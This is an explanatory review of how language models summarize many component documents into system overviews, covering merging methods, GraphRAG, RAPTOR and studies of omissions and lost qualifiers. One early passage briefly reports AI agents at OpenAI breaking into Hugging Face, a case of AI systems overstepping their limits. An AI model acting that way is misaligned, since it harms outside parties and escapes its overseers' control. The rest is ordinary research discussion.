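# How faithfully language models combine many component-level explanations into an overview of a whole system

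## What it means to build an overview from component explanations

People usually document large systems one part at a time. Programmers write notes on each module of a codebase, research groups publish their own trials of a drug, and accident investigators collect hundreds of logs and interviews. Until recently, anyone who needed an account of the whole had to find a person who had read all the parts, or enough of them to be confident. Engineers and researchers now often give this job to a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to summarize and write prose. The model processes the separate documents, sometimes over hundreds of calls, and produces one text.

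A component document is a text that describes or assesses one part of a larger whole, such as a module's documentation or a trial report. An overview is a single text, made from many component documents, that is meant to describe the whole. People want an overview because they don't have time to read the component documents, and for the same reason few of them can check it.

### Four kinds of material

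Code is the plainest case. In *CodeWiki*, Hoang, Le-Anh and colleagues (2025) built a system that writes a manual for an entire software repository, and tested it on repositories of up to about 1.4 million lines. Model-driven agents with access to the source code first document the lowest-level modules. For each higher-level module, a model then receives the documentation of the modules beneath it, a tree of all the modules, and their dependencies. Source code is not among the listed inputs at that stage, so the top page of the manual is based on descriptions of code.

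A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a blood-pressure drug may find forty trial reports, each with its own dose, length of follow-up and type of patient. The overview in this case is a review article on how well the drug works, for whom and at what risk. Much of the useful information is in the differences between the trials, and a short text has little room to describe them.

Incident investigators have to review many records in little time. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside investigators then had six days on OpenAI's premises to review about 1,300 long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to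 "often-unreliable AI agents".

Component explanations can also describe the inside of a neural network. Interpretability researchers, who study how models compute their answers, break a model's activity into features, which are internal units that respond to some pattern in the text. A question such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" activates many features. Some help the model get from Dallas to Texas, and others from Texas to Austin. In *ADAG* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues automated the explanation of such chains. Their program groups features that have similar roles. Language models then describe what text activates each group and which next words the group makes more likely, and another model condenses these descriptions for a human reader.

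### The 2021 book experiment

The usual way to summarize long material with a model is hierarchical merging, in which the model summarizes pieces and then summarizes the summaries until one text remains. Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *BOOOOKSCORE*, trace the method to a 2021 OpenAI experiment, which Wu, Ouyang and colleagues describe in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They used GPT-3, which could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 words, while the books they trained it on averaged over 100,000 words. They cut each book into about 200 passages, had the model summarize every passage, joined the results in groups of ten or so and had it summarize those, usually for three rounds of merging. Dynamically Typed's newsletter item *OpenAI Summarizing Books* gives the word counts for OpenAI's demonstration on *Romeo and Juliet*: 25,433 words of play became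 5,809 words of section summaries, then 692, then 116. Each model call that turns a longer text into a shorter one is a compression step, so the model had to keep a fact from the play through three compression steps for it to appear in the final summary.

OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presents the project as work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Such training depends on people who can tell a good output from a bad one, and people lose that ability as tasks get harder. Wu and colleagues argued that if a task is divided into steps small enough for a person to judge, a model can be trained on those judgments without anyone having to judge the whole. Their labelers, the people paid to write and rate summaries, took over 12 hours on average to read a book and more than another hour to summarize it, over 50 times as long as a single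 step of the divided task. A labeler who worked on one passage needed about two and a half minutes to read it and a minute and a half to compare two summaries. The alternative to dividing the task, in their view, was to train on something easy to measure, such as the accuracy of individual sentences, that only loosely matches what people want from a summary.

Wu and colleagues then tested summaries of whole books. Two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated its summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5 percent of the best model's summaries earned a 6, about the average for a human-written summary, and over 15 percent earned a 5, but the model's average was well below the human one. Full-book summaries also scored significantly lower than the output of any individual step, which they attributed to accumulated error. Errors could accumulate because labelers judged each merge only against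 the text the model had received for it, so a summary that repeated a mistake from an earlier one could still count as accurate. The researchers would have preferred to let labelers check the book, but the models' short context window and the added complexity ruled this out.

The result can therefore be poor even when a person has approved every step, and some of the failures did not come from careless steps. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote "her hand in marriage." Wu and colleagues also worried about themes that build up through small details, such as a growing resentment, when no single detail is important enough to include in the summary of its chapter. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention his presidency.

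A smaller exercise, using questions about books and films, gives a rough idea of how much information the summaries preserved. The researchers judged that 10 of 100 questions could be answered correctly from the final summaries alone, and another 12 partly. When they included the question in the prompt at every step, 29 could be answered correctly and 8 partly. They warn that a substantial share of the questions seemed to belong to the wrong book, so the absolute numbers deserve little weight. The difference between the two runs is more interesting, because the source texts were the same and only the inclusion of the question had changed.

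Model summaries may work better for manuals and reports than for novels. Six of the 40 test books were nonfiction, and their summaries ranked first, second, fourth, fifth, seventh and eleventh in the ratings. Wu and colleagues rightly call this weak evidence, since there were only six books, but component documents do resemble nonfiction more than they resemble mystery novels. The layered summaries also let a reader who doubted an isolated fact in the final text trace it back through the layers to the original passage.

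### Five terms and one badly summarized sentence

Faithfulness is the degree to which the sources support the statements in a summary. Coverage is the share of important source facts that appear in the summary. A hallucination is a statement in the summary that the sources contradict or do not support. An omission is a source fact that the reader needed but that is missing from the summary. A qualifier is wording that limits a claim, such as a condition, a caveat, a degree of uncertainty, or the population studied.

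A trial report might say, "In adults under 65 with healthy kidneys, the drug lowered blood pressure by an average of 8 points over twelve weeks, but 2 of the 140 patients who took it fainted and went to hospital." Each of these summaries has one main fault.

| Faulty summary | Fault |
|---|---|
| In adults under 65 with healthy kidneys, the drug lowered blood pressure by an average of 8 points over twelve weeks. | Omission: the fainting is missing. |
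| In adults under 65 with healthy kidneys, the drug lowered blood pressure by an average of 8 points over twelve weeks and prevented strokes, but 2 of 140 patients fainted and went to hospital. | Hallucination: the source contains nothing about strokes. |
| The drug lowers blood pressure by an average of 8 points, but 2 of 140 patients fainted and went to hospital. | Lost qualifiers: the age limit, the healthy kidneys and the twelve weeks are gone. |
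| In adults under 65 with healthy kidneys, the drug lowered blood pressure by an average of 8 points over twelve weeks, and this drop made 2 of 140 patients faint and go to hospital. | Hallucination by conflation: two facts from the source now stand as cause and effect. |

The summary without the fainting is faithful but has poor coverage, while the one with the strokes keeps every source fact but is unfaithful. Lost qualifiers are harder to classify. A claim about patients in general is unfaithful because it goes beyond what the trial supports, but the error comes from leaving words out. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) has a category for statements whose meaning changes because crucial context is missing, called decontextualization, and lists it next to conflation. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) treats missing qualifications as omissions, and 24 of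 its 80 test cases are missing qualifications. Error rates from different research groups therefore don't always measure the same thing. Lost qualifiers also occur in summaries of research, and *LLM or Human?* (2026), in a review of earlier studies, cites cases where models overstated the results.

Every summary leaves something out, and whether an omission is a fault also depends on who is reading. A measure that ignores this can give a low score to a summary that is consistent with its source. The model in *Focus On Facts* (2026), which scores how closely two texts agree on the facts, gave 0.45 to a summary of a football story that human experts had rated 5 out of 5 for consistency. The summary lacked some of the article's details. In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (2026), judges looked for distortions in summaries and stories that models had made from real events, and they accepted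 more than half of the selective omissions as warranted for the narrator in question. How meaningful a coverage score is depends on the list of important facts behind it, which someone has to draw up. Karkehabadi and colleagues' method tests whether a summary depends on a given fact, but choosing the facts is outside its scope.

### How true sentences mislead

Suppose a doctor reads only the summary that leaves out the fainting. Everything in it is correct, and she prescribes the drug to a patient who lives alone and has fallen before. She reasonably assumed that a summary of a drug trial would mention any serious side effects, so she concluded there were none. Readers often draw conclusions from what a summary leaves out, and they are usually right to do so.

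Similarly, *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) reports that news previews that look factual can lead readers to wrong conclusions by withholding critical conditions, even when they contain no false statements. Most of the misleading headlines in its sample kept the full story's topic but changed its perspective or implication. In the most common cases, adding the missing background or condition was often enough to prevent the wrong inference, so a writer who knows what is missing can fix the problem easily.

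An overview can go wrong like this in more ways than a headline can. For example, the notes for thirty software modules might each mention a small workaround for the same unreliable database. No workaround is important enough to include in its own module's summary, so all thirty are lost at the first compression step. The overview then accurately describes thirty modules that do their jobs, but omits the database problem. A reader who checked the overview against the module summaries would find no errors, and would not learn about the problem until the database failed.

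### Two expectations

The hope is that overviews will let a few people understand systems with more component explanations than anyone could read. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) offers a small example. Attribution graphs map the features behind one particular output, and sorting those features into groups by hand takes a long time. The researchers had a language model sort them using short descriptions of each feature. On 100 questions of the Dallas type, it found the group for the intermediate step, the state, in 97. They then used the same procedure on 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia text and had a model flag the ones that deserved a person's attention. The result on the Dallas-type questions is reassuring because the intermediate step was known in advance. The work on the Wikipedia graphs was open-ended exploration, which the researchers present as a proof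 of concept.

One worry is that people can read an overview easily but cannot see its errors. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave 800 people one AI explanation each of a moral judgment about an image and a short text, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. People flagged 69 percent of the explanations with a planted contradiction and 66 percent of those with a hallucination, but only 39 percent of those with an omission. They also flagged 15.5 percent of the explanations without errors, so some of the omissions they caught were probably lucky guesses. Models given the same test also did much worse on omissions than on the other errors. These percentages may not carry over to overviews, because the explanations were chains of reasoning rather than summaries of documents. But the participants had the image and text in front of them, while readers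 of an overview usually don't have the source open.

Being skeptical of AI summaries may not protect readers much from their influence. In *First Impressions* (2026), people who saw AI summaries alongside user reviews ranked the summaries below the reviews, but the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as people ranked them that way.

An overview might be right about nearly everything and still omit the one thing that mattered. Finding out how often that happens requires comparing overviews with their sources, which is expensive. Chang and colleagues collected 1,193 human annotations of coherence errors in GPT-4's summaries of 100 new books. They did not directly evaluate faithfulness, because the books were too long for any existing method.

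## How documents are split, summarized and merged

Suppose a company has 1,000 2,000-word documents, one for each component of a large system. Together they come to two million words, or roughly 2.7 million tokens. The company wants a 2,000-word overview, which leaves two words per document.

The summarizing method can't change that ratio, but it does affect how much of the material is in the model's input when content is cut, and how many rounds of cutting a fact goes through. Most methods split the job into many calls because the context window limits how much text a model can process in one call.

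### Hierarchical merging

Chang and colleagues give the full procedure in their study of book summaries. A program cuts the text into chunks, each ending at the end of a sentence, and the model summarizes each chunk in a separate call. The program then puts as many consecutive summaries into a prompt as will fit, and the model merges them into one. From the second merge at any level onward, the prompt also includes the summary the model has just written at that level, as context for what came before. The prompt must leave room for the answer, so if the context window holds W tokens and a summary at this level may take up G, the whole prompt must stay below W − G. The program repeats the merging until one summary is left. If a summary exceeds its limit, the program has the model try again, up to a fixed number of times.

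In the example, each document is one chunk and the model merges ten summaries at a time. The summary lengths in this table are one plausible choice.

| Stage | Calls | Words in, per call | Words out, per call | Words left per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize each document | 1,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 500 |
| First merge | 100 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Second merge | 10 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20 |
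| Third merge | 1 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 2 |

That makes 1,111 calls and three levels of merging, so a fact that reaches the overview has gone through four compression steps.

The model summarizes each document without access to the others, then merges the summaries ten at a time without access to the source text. If a fact in document 3 matters only because of a fact in document 870, the two first appear in the same prompt at the third round of merging, and only if both were kept through three earlier compression steps.

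### Incremental updating

One method is to have the model work through the documents in order. It summarizes the first document. At each later step, it receives the current summary and the next document, and revises the summary. Chang and colleagues found that models kept adding to the summary and rarely removed anything, so they had to write a separate prompt telling the model to compress the summary whenever it grew too long.

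The model reads each new document alongside a running summary of the earlier ones. If document 12 describes an unreliable database and the summary still mentions it, the model can recognize the same database in document 300. But the model can't reread earlier documents, so if it dropped the database from the summary at document 50, document 300 will look like the first mention.

The method also treats documents unequally. The model may rewrite what it kept from document 1 as many as 999 times, while what it takes from document 1,000 goes straight into the overview. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) describes the same problem in systems that merge retrieved passages one pair at a time. Reducing N passages to M can then put an early passage through N − M rewrites. Merging all the passages in pairs, round by round, takes about log₂(N/M) rounds. For 1,000 documents and one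 overview, this reduces the 999 rewrites to 10, and merging ten at a time reduces them to three. Merging in rounds is also faster, because the calls within a round can run at the same time.

### The 2023 comparison

Chang and colleagues tried both methods on their 100 new books and found that merging produced more readable summaries with the models of 2023. Annotators marked 840 confusing passages in GPT-4's incremental summaries and 353 in its merged ones. The researchers also built an automatic score, the percentage of sentences in a summary that contain no such problem. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, GPT-4's merged summaries scored 89.1 and its incremental ones scored 82.5.

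The annotators' preferences were less one-sided. They compared 100 pairs of summaries and preferred the merged one overall in 54 and the incremental one in 44. For level of detail, they preferred the incremental summary in 83 pairs and the merged one in 11, and some were willing to accept a less coherent text to get that detail.

Updating seems to have scored lower mainly because the summary was updated so many times. Claude 2, which could process much longer chunks, scored 78.6 when it updated its summary every 2,048 tokens and 90.9 when it did so every 88,000, about the same as when it merged. But neither the annotators nor the model that computed the score had the text of the book, so they could not detect omissions. With the long chunks, Claude 2 tended to leave out key information from the beginning and middle of a book. Its summary of a family saga omitted the entire story of the first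 generation.

### Single-pass summarization

The simplest method is to give the model all the source text at once and ask for one summary. Each fact is then compressed only once, and all the facts are in the same prompt. For texts that are short enough, this seems to work slightly better than updating. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 summarize science-fiction stories of 4,000 to 6,000 words both ways, and the single-pass summaries shared slightly more wording with human ones (ROUGE-L scores of 14.9 against 13.7 or less).

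A model may not use everything in a long input. For example, Claude 2 left out the first generation, even though that part of the book was in its prompt at some point. Much of the work since 2023 has therefore focused on choosing better input for each call.

### Grouping by subject

Hierarchical merging combines adjacent documents, but the order of component documents may be arbitrary. *RAPTOR* (Sarthi, Abdullah and colleagues, 2024) groups passages by meaning instead. It splits the text into passages of about 100 tokens and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages about similar things. A clustering algorithm sorts the passages into groups, and a model summarizes each group. The program then embeds the summaries and repeats the process until no further grouping is possible.

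The algorithm estimates how likely each passage is to belong to each group, so a passage that touches on two subjects can go into two groups. The program chooses the number of groups that minimizes the Bayesian information criterion, k ln N − 2 ln L, where N is the number of passages, k is the number of parameters in the clustering model, and L measures how well the model fits the passages. Extra groups improve the fit but add parameters, and the criterion balances the two.

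Grouping passages could preserve some of what ordinary merging loses. In the earlier example of thirty software modules that each work around the same unreliable database, the thirty mentions might fall into one group, and the model would then process them together. This requires passages short enough that each is mostly about the workaround.

Sarthi and colleagues built RAPTOR to answer questions. It searches the original passages and all layers of summaries together for the roughly 20 texts closest to the question. With GPT-4, it reached 82.6 percent on QuALITY, a multiple-choice test about passages of some 5,000 tokens, where the previous best was 62.3 percent. Most of that gain probably came from GPT-4, because adding only the tree of summaries, with the same answering model and search method, raised accuracy from 54.9 to 56.6 percent. RAPTOR had a clearer advantage over the 2021 OpenAI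 method, which used only the top summary. On questions about whole books and film scripts, with the same answering model, RAPTOR scored 30.8 on ROUGE-L and the OpenAI method scored 21.6. This suggests that the lower layers are worth keeping after the overview is finished.

RAPTOR needed changes before it could handle larger collections. *Realize What Matters* (2026) raised the passage length to about 2,000 tokens to make the method affordable. It also raised the maximum text per group from about 3,500 tokens to 40,000, and the summary length from 100 tokens to 400. One summary may therefore cover text 100 times its own length, compared with 35 times before. A 2,000-token passage also contains most of a 2,000-word document, so a brief mention of a database would hardly affect which group the passage joins. *Storyline Trees* (2026) changes the grouping itself in one version, which groups only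 neighboring passages and so keeps the events of a story in order.

### Summaries of a graph

*From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) introduced GraphRAG, which groups material by the people, organizations and other entities it mentions. A model reads the collection in chunks of 600 tokens and lists the entities in each chunk and the relationships between them, with a short description of each. The program combines entries with identical names. This produces a graph, a network with entities as points and relationships as lines. An algorithm divides the network into communities of closely connected entities, then divides those again where it can. The model writes a report on each community.

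To answer a question about the whole collection, the program shuffles the reports and divides them among several model calls. In each call, the model writes a partial answer and rates its helpfulness from 0 to 100. The program discards answers rated 0 and adds the rest to a prompt, most helpful first, until the prompt is full. The model then combines the answers in the prompt into one.

When the program assembles a report on one of the smallest communities, it adds descriptions until it runs out of room, starting with the best-connected entities, so those with few connections are the most likely to be left out. The lists can also contain claims that aren't in the text. In an example Edge and colleagues use to explain the method, a news item mentions that Quantum Systems acquired the chipmaker NeoChip in 2016 and that NeoChip's shares have begun trading. The extracted relationship is that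 Quantum Systems owned NeoChip until it went public, but the item doesn't mention an end to the ownership, and a parent company can keep its shares after a listing.

Edge and colleagues tested GraphRAG on about a million tokens of podcast transcripts and 1.7 million tokens of news, with 125 broad questions for each. They compared it with ordinary retrieval, which fetches only the passages most similar to the question. A language model judged which answer covered the question more fully. Methods that drew on the whole collection won 72 to 83 percent of the comparisons.

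One of the winning methods used no graph and produced the same kind of partial answers directly from the source text. Against this method, GraphRAG won 57 percent of comparisons on the podcasts and 64 percent on the news with its more detailed reports. This small lead disappeared when the researchers counted factual claims. Answers averaged 31 to 34 claims with or without the graph, and 25 to 27 with ordinary retrieval. So most of the benefit came from covering all the material, and the graph mainly reduced the number of tokens this required. The top-level reports took over 97 percent fewer tokens per question than the source text. The count doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones, and Edge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare how often the methods made things up.

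LLM judges turned out to be a weak basis for such claims. In *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran LightRAG, a similar system, twice on the same questions and had a judge compare the two sets of answers. One set won 90 percent of the time because its answers were longer and came first in the prompt. Among answers of about 200 tokens, a difference of 25 tokens could produce a gap of more than 50 points. Zeng and colleagues then matched the lengths, judged each pair in both orders, repeated the evaluation and allowed ties. GraphRAG still ranked slightly above ordinary retrieval, but LightRAG ranked below ordinary retrieval.

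Some of this criticism applies less to the original study, since Edge and colleagues allowed ties and ran each comparison five times. Zeng and colleagues also asked about particular entities or parts of the graph, where GraphRAG's advantage should be smaller. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (2025) again found that the judges favored whichever answer came first, but after averaging over both orders, it still found that GraphRAG's answers covered a wider range of points. The gain in breadth is probably real, though smaller than the first win rates suggested.

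### One agent per document

*SPD-RAG* (Akay, Kartal and colleagues, 2026) gives each document its own agent, a model that can run searches and decide what to do next. A coordinating model turns the user's question into a list of things to extract, without information about what the documents are. Each agent then searches its document up to five times, for each search receives five passages of at most 1,000 tokens, and reports what it found.

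The program groups similar reports into batches of up to 750,000 tokens, and a model merges each batch. This repeats if more than one text remains. At every level, the model is instructed to preserve exact numbers, names, dates and caveats, and to discard whatever doesn't help answer the question. If a round fails to reduce the number of texts, the program puts them all into one batch so that the process ends.

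The agents work at the same time, without access to one another's findings, and search only for what the coordinator listed. This suits a question such as which of eleven companies had the highest revenue. It is riskier for an overview of a system with unknown faults, because the coordinator can't list a fault that nobody has thought of.

The coordinator in SPD-RAG gives its instructions once, while other systems have agents that manage sub-agents throughout the work. Akay and colleagues describe LongAgent, in which a leading agent directs a discussion among agents that each hold part of a long document, and MegaAgent, which splits a task over several levels and has run with up to 590 agents. Such a manager could send an agent back to the source when two reports conflict, which a plain merge doesn't allow.

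Coordination seems to limit the spread of errors. Akay and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and others of 180 arrangements of agents, in which errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and 4.4-fold under a central coordinator. The study covered agent systems in general, so the figures may not apply to overviews. It also found that coordination overhead grew faster than the number of agents.

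### Whether longer context windows make merging unnecessary

*Scaling Multi-Document Event Summarization* (Pratapa and Mitamura, February 2025) compared the main methods with roughly 100 documents per summary. It limited every method to 128,000 tokens of source text, which the models could process in one call. For retrieval, the program picked the most relevant documents, up to 32,000 tokens, and the model summarized only those. The scores below, out of 100, are for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and measure how closely the facts in its summaries match those in a reference summary.

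| Collection | Documents per summary | Single pass | Retrieval | Hierarchical merging | Incremental updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummHay (synthetic news and conversations) | 100 | 33.9 | 35.3 | 16.0 | 23.2 |
| Background (history of news events) | 186 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 13.1 | 10.0 |
| WCEP (news events) | 76 | 30.7 | 29.7 | 26.2 | 24.0 |

Three other models gave broadly similar results, although one did almost as well with merging as with a single pass on WCEP. Pratapa also rated the summaries for 62 SummHay examples without knowing which method had produced them, and picked the merged summary as the worst 44 times and the retrieval summary 4 times. The merged summaries were shorter, averaging 106 words against 162 for the single pass. This may explain part of the gap, although the researchers saw no clear link between length and the share of reference facts included.

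The model had usually found the important facts at some stage but dropped them in later calls. Pratapa and Mitamura checked the intermediate summaries and found that the best of them contained more of the reference facts than the final summary did, and often more than the single-pass summary. When they let the model merge up to 32,000 tokens at a time instead of 4,000, the results barely improved.

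Retrieval did well here partly because SummHay includes a specific question about each collection and the WCEP articles repeat one another. A set of component documents has much less repetition. In the 1,000-document example, 32,000 tokens would hold about twelve documents, and the overview would contain nothing about the other 988.

More recent evidence also mostly favors the single pass. Akay and colleagues tested SPD-RAG on 102 questions about financial reports and academic papers, each with 200,000 to 250,000 tokens of source text. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model with a context window of a million tokens, scored 68.0 out of 100 when it received all the text at once. SPD-RAG scored 58.1 at 38 percent of the cost, and ordinary retrieval scored 33.0. The single pass and SPD-RAG scored almost the same on questions that compare a few figures across documents (42.7 against 42.2), where the agents'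 reports are essentially a table. When the documents fit comfortably in the context window, splitting them saves money but tends to reduce quality.

The 1,000 documents would not fit, because they are more than twice as long as that window. Pratapa and Mitamura recommend combining compression with long context windows, which here could mean summarizing each document in 500 words and giving the model all 1,000 summaries at once. The summaries would total about 670,000 tokens, and each fact would be compressed twice instead of four times. It is uncertain whether a model would make good use of so many summaries in one prompt. In the SPD-RAG experiments, each answer combined an average of eleven reports, which all fit into a single merge, so the repeated merging never ran. Akay and colleagues leave tests with hundreds or thousands of documents to future work.

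## Which facts are left out

If each of the 1,000 documents in the earlier example contains 40 facts, and the 2,000-word overview has room for 200, any model must leave out 39,800 of the 40,000 facts. Unless some sentences combine facts from several documents, at least 800 documents contribute nothing to the overview.

Most of those losses are harmless. The harmful ones occur when the model ranks facts badly and gives one of the 200 places to a minor fact instead of one the reader needed. A longer overview would reduce the losses caused by lack of space, but a model that ranks facts badly can still leave out an important one when there is plenty of room.

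### Survival over four steps

If 0.5 percent of facts remain after four compression steps, each step keeps an average of about 27 percent of the facts it receives (the fourth root of 0.005). An important fact needs a much higher chance of being kept at each step, because if the model keeps it with probability p each time, independently, it reaches the overview with probability p⁴.

| Chance of survival at each step | After one step | After two steps | After four steps |
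|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 27% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 70% | 70% | 49% | 24% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 66% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 96% |

Suppose 100 of the 40,000 facts must appear in the overview. If the model keeps 90 percent of these at each step, about 34 are lost by the end, although someone who checked any single step would find nine out of ten intact. To deliver 95 of the 100, the model would have to keep almost 99 percent at every step.

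Using fewer steps helps only if the model can discard more facts at each step without losing more of the important ones. With two steps that each keep 90 percent of the important facts, 19 of the 100 are lost. But the model then has to discard 93 percent of all facts at each step, compared with 73 percent when there are four steps.

Treating the steps as independent is a simplification, because a fact that the model ranks high once will probably rank high again. If the ranking never changed, every fact that passed the first step would pass all of them, and a 70 percent rate at the first step would leave 70 percent at the end instead of 24. The real figure is probably between the two. The cuts also differ in size. In the earlier example, the model shortens each document to a quarter of its length at the start, but the last merge shortens its input to a tenth. The hardest cut therefore comes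 last, when the facts that have survived three rounds are ranked against the best from every other group.

### What models treat as important

In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025) had 13 models summarize the same texts in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words, assuming that a model with less room drops the least important content first. They measured how well the summaries at each length answered questions such as what treatment a trial had used, and used the results to infer how each model ranks information. The rankings had a correlation of about 0.98 between repeated runs, so running a summary again is unlikely to bring back a type of fact that the model ranks low.

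The models' rankings had little in common with people's. Eighteen experts rated the importance of the same questions, and their ratings correlated with the models' behavior at 0.24 on average and 0.35 for the best model, compared with 0.22 for summaries made of randomly chosen sentences. But correlations between the experts themselves averaged only 0.37 across the four fields, ranging from 0.60 for meeting transcripts and 0.46 for clinical trials down to 0.16 for astrophysics papers. Some of the apparently bad ranking is therefore ordinary disagreement about what matters. The experts also rated questions in the abstract, and might have chosen differently if they had written summaries.

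Clinical trials are a more worrying example because the readers, three physicians, all rated a trial's statistical results 5 out of 5 for importance. Model summaries implied a rating of 2.5, although asking directly produced a 4. Across models, the correlation between stated priorities and those implied by the summaries averaged only 0.33, so asking a model what is important is a poor way to predict what it will leave out.

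Elaraby and Litman (2025), in *ARC*, measured how much summaries leave out of 1,049 legal opinions and 40 computer graphics articles. They broke the most important arguments in each text into single facts, and an LLM judge marked each fact as present, missing or misstated in summaries written by eight open models. Between 28 and 56 percent of the facts were missing, depending on the model, the collection of texts and the judge, while less than 6 percent were misstated.

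The legal opinions were harder. Arguments make up only about 8 percent of their text but two thirds of the human-written reference summaries. On a coverage scale from 0 to 1, the best model scored between 0.68 and 0.73, depending on the sample and on which judge did the scoring. The reference summaries scored about 0.98, but this mostly confirms that the scoring works, because those same summaries defined which arguments counted as important. A summary by a second lawyer who chose different arguments would also have scored lower.

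The comparison with people is fairer for the graphics articles, where annotators had rated the relevance of each sentence separately. Human summaries of these articles scored 0.84 with one judge and 0.81 with the other, so people also left out between a sixth and a fifth of the most relevant material. The best model scored 0.80 and 0.81, with a small advantage because its target length was that of the longest human summary. Arguments make up three quarters of the text in these articles, so they are hard to miss. Legal opinions are a closer match for a component document that has one important warning in forty paragraphs.

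In the legal opinions, models covered the court's conclusions better than the issues or the reasons, even when the arguments were similar in length and position. If models treat audit reports the same way, their overviews will include the verdict that a component passed more often than the reasons for it or any qualifiers in those reasons. Vivid wording may also make models more likely to include a fact, but neither study tested this. A test would present the same fact in the same place, once in plain words and once in vivid ones.

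The models in the ARC study had at most 14 billion parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best current systems. Larger models also tend to omit more than they invent. In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, summarize 100 civil rights lawsuits. They compared the results with summaries by legal experts on 26 items, such as the filing date, the parties and the terms of any settlement. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. About 67 percent of the details it gave on these items matched the expert's, but it included only 55 percent of the expert's details.

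Lack of space doesn't explain all of the omissions. For the longest cases, the experts wrote about 1,200 words on average, while the commercial models other than GPT-5 typically wrote 500 to 800. The models and the experts also chose very different facts outside the 26 items, and the best model scored 17 out of 100 for agreement on them.

### Summary of a Haystack

Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Summary of a Haystack*, planted the facts that a summary should include, so they didn't have to judge afterwards which ones belonged. They had a model write sets of about 100 documents on one topic, such as students discussing an exam, with a list of specific statements to include in each document. A student's advice to take a five-minute break after every 25 minutes of study might appear in documents 8, 32, 79, 83 and 95. The model under test then received a question about one subtopic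 and the number of points to make, and had to answer in bullet points that cited the documents.

Each planted statement scores 100 for coverage if the summary contains it fully, 50 if partly and 0 if not. The citation score measures how closely the cited documents match the right ones. The researchers multiply the two scores for each statement and average the results to get the joint score. In their worked example, a summary covers one of three statements fully and one partly, so its coverage is 50, but poor citations reduce its joint score to 22.

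The best models of 2024 covered most of the planted statements. Claude 3 Opus scored 76 for coverage with all the documents in its prompt, and 81 when it received only a selection of the most relevant ones. Two people who worked from the relevant documents for two hours per summary scored 74.5, so they missed about a quarter of the material. Their scores were still rising slowly when time ran out, and together they wrote only ten summaries. The two people did better on the joint score, 56 against 45 for the best model, because they cited their sources more accurately.

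It is hard to say how today's models would score. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) reused the 92 tasks with 15 models, some of them newer, but with smaller document sets, so its results are not comparable with the originals. The nearest recent evidence comes from *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), which compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on five collections. Raters who did not know who had written each summary ranked the human one above any given model's in 66 to 90 percent of cases. They also rated the human summaries as more informative, though they were shorter relative to their sources, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better on coherence.

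These results seem to conflict with the haystack test, where people covered less than Claude 3 Opus. One likely reason is that the haystack test requires little judgment about importance. The question identifies the subtopic, the prompt specifies the number of points, and every planted statement about that subtopic counts equally. Models are good at collecting such statements from a long text. The writers in the 2026 comparison had to decide what was worth telling. But that comparison rated informativeness on a five-point scale, so it doesn't show how many important facts each side left out.

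### Position in the input

Models tend to draw on the beginning and end of a long input more than the middle. Elaraby and Litman found this in all eight models they tested. In the legal opinions, coverage was lower when the important arguments came later, but the correlations were weak, between −0.09 and −0.37, and some were not statistically significant. The graphics articles showed no consistent effect, probably because most of their important material is in the parts that models draw on most.

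Laban and colleagues tested position directly by moving the relevant documents to the top or bottom of the prompt. The table gives joint scores.

| Model | Relevant documents at the top | At the bottom | In random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.8 | 24.1 | 11.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20.4 | 28.0 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.1 | 38.9 | 37.9 |

All three models did worst when the documents were in random order, as they would be in most real collections. Position may not fully explain this, because sorting also puts the relevant documents next to each other. The joint score also depends on citations, so the gaps may overstate the effect on coverage.

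Developers have published little evidence on whether newer models still have this weakness. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) lists the reported results for four recent long-context models on seven tests of this kind. Kimi-K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro have no reported results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has one, for its base version, and GLM-5.1 has three, all from a smaller stand-in model.

Length alone seems to lower scores moderately as long as the text fits in the context window. *MMLDSum-LLM* (2026) reports that completeness scores for the top commercial models fell only moderately as documents grew to 64,000 tokens. Some models with windows of 32,000 tokens did much worse on the longest documents because the program had to cut the text to fit. In the lawsuit study, the three models that accept a million tokens had overall scores 4 to 11 points lower, out of 100, on cases of 512,000 tokens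 than on cases of 32,000.

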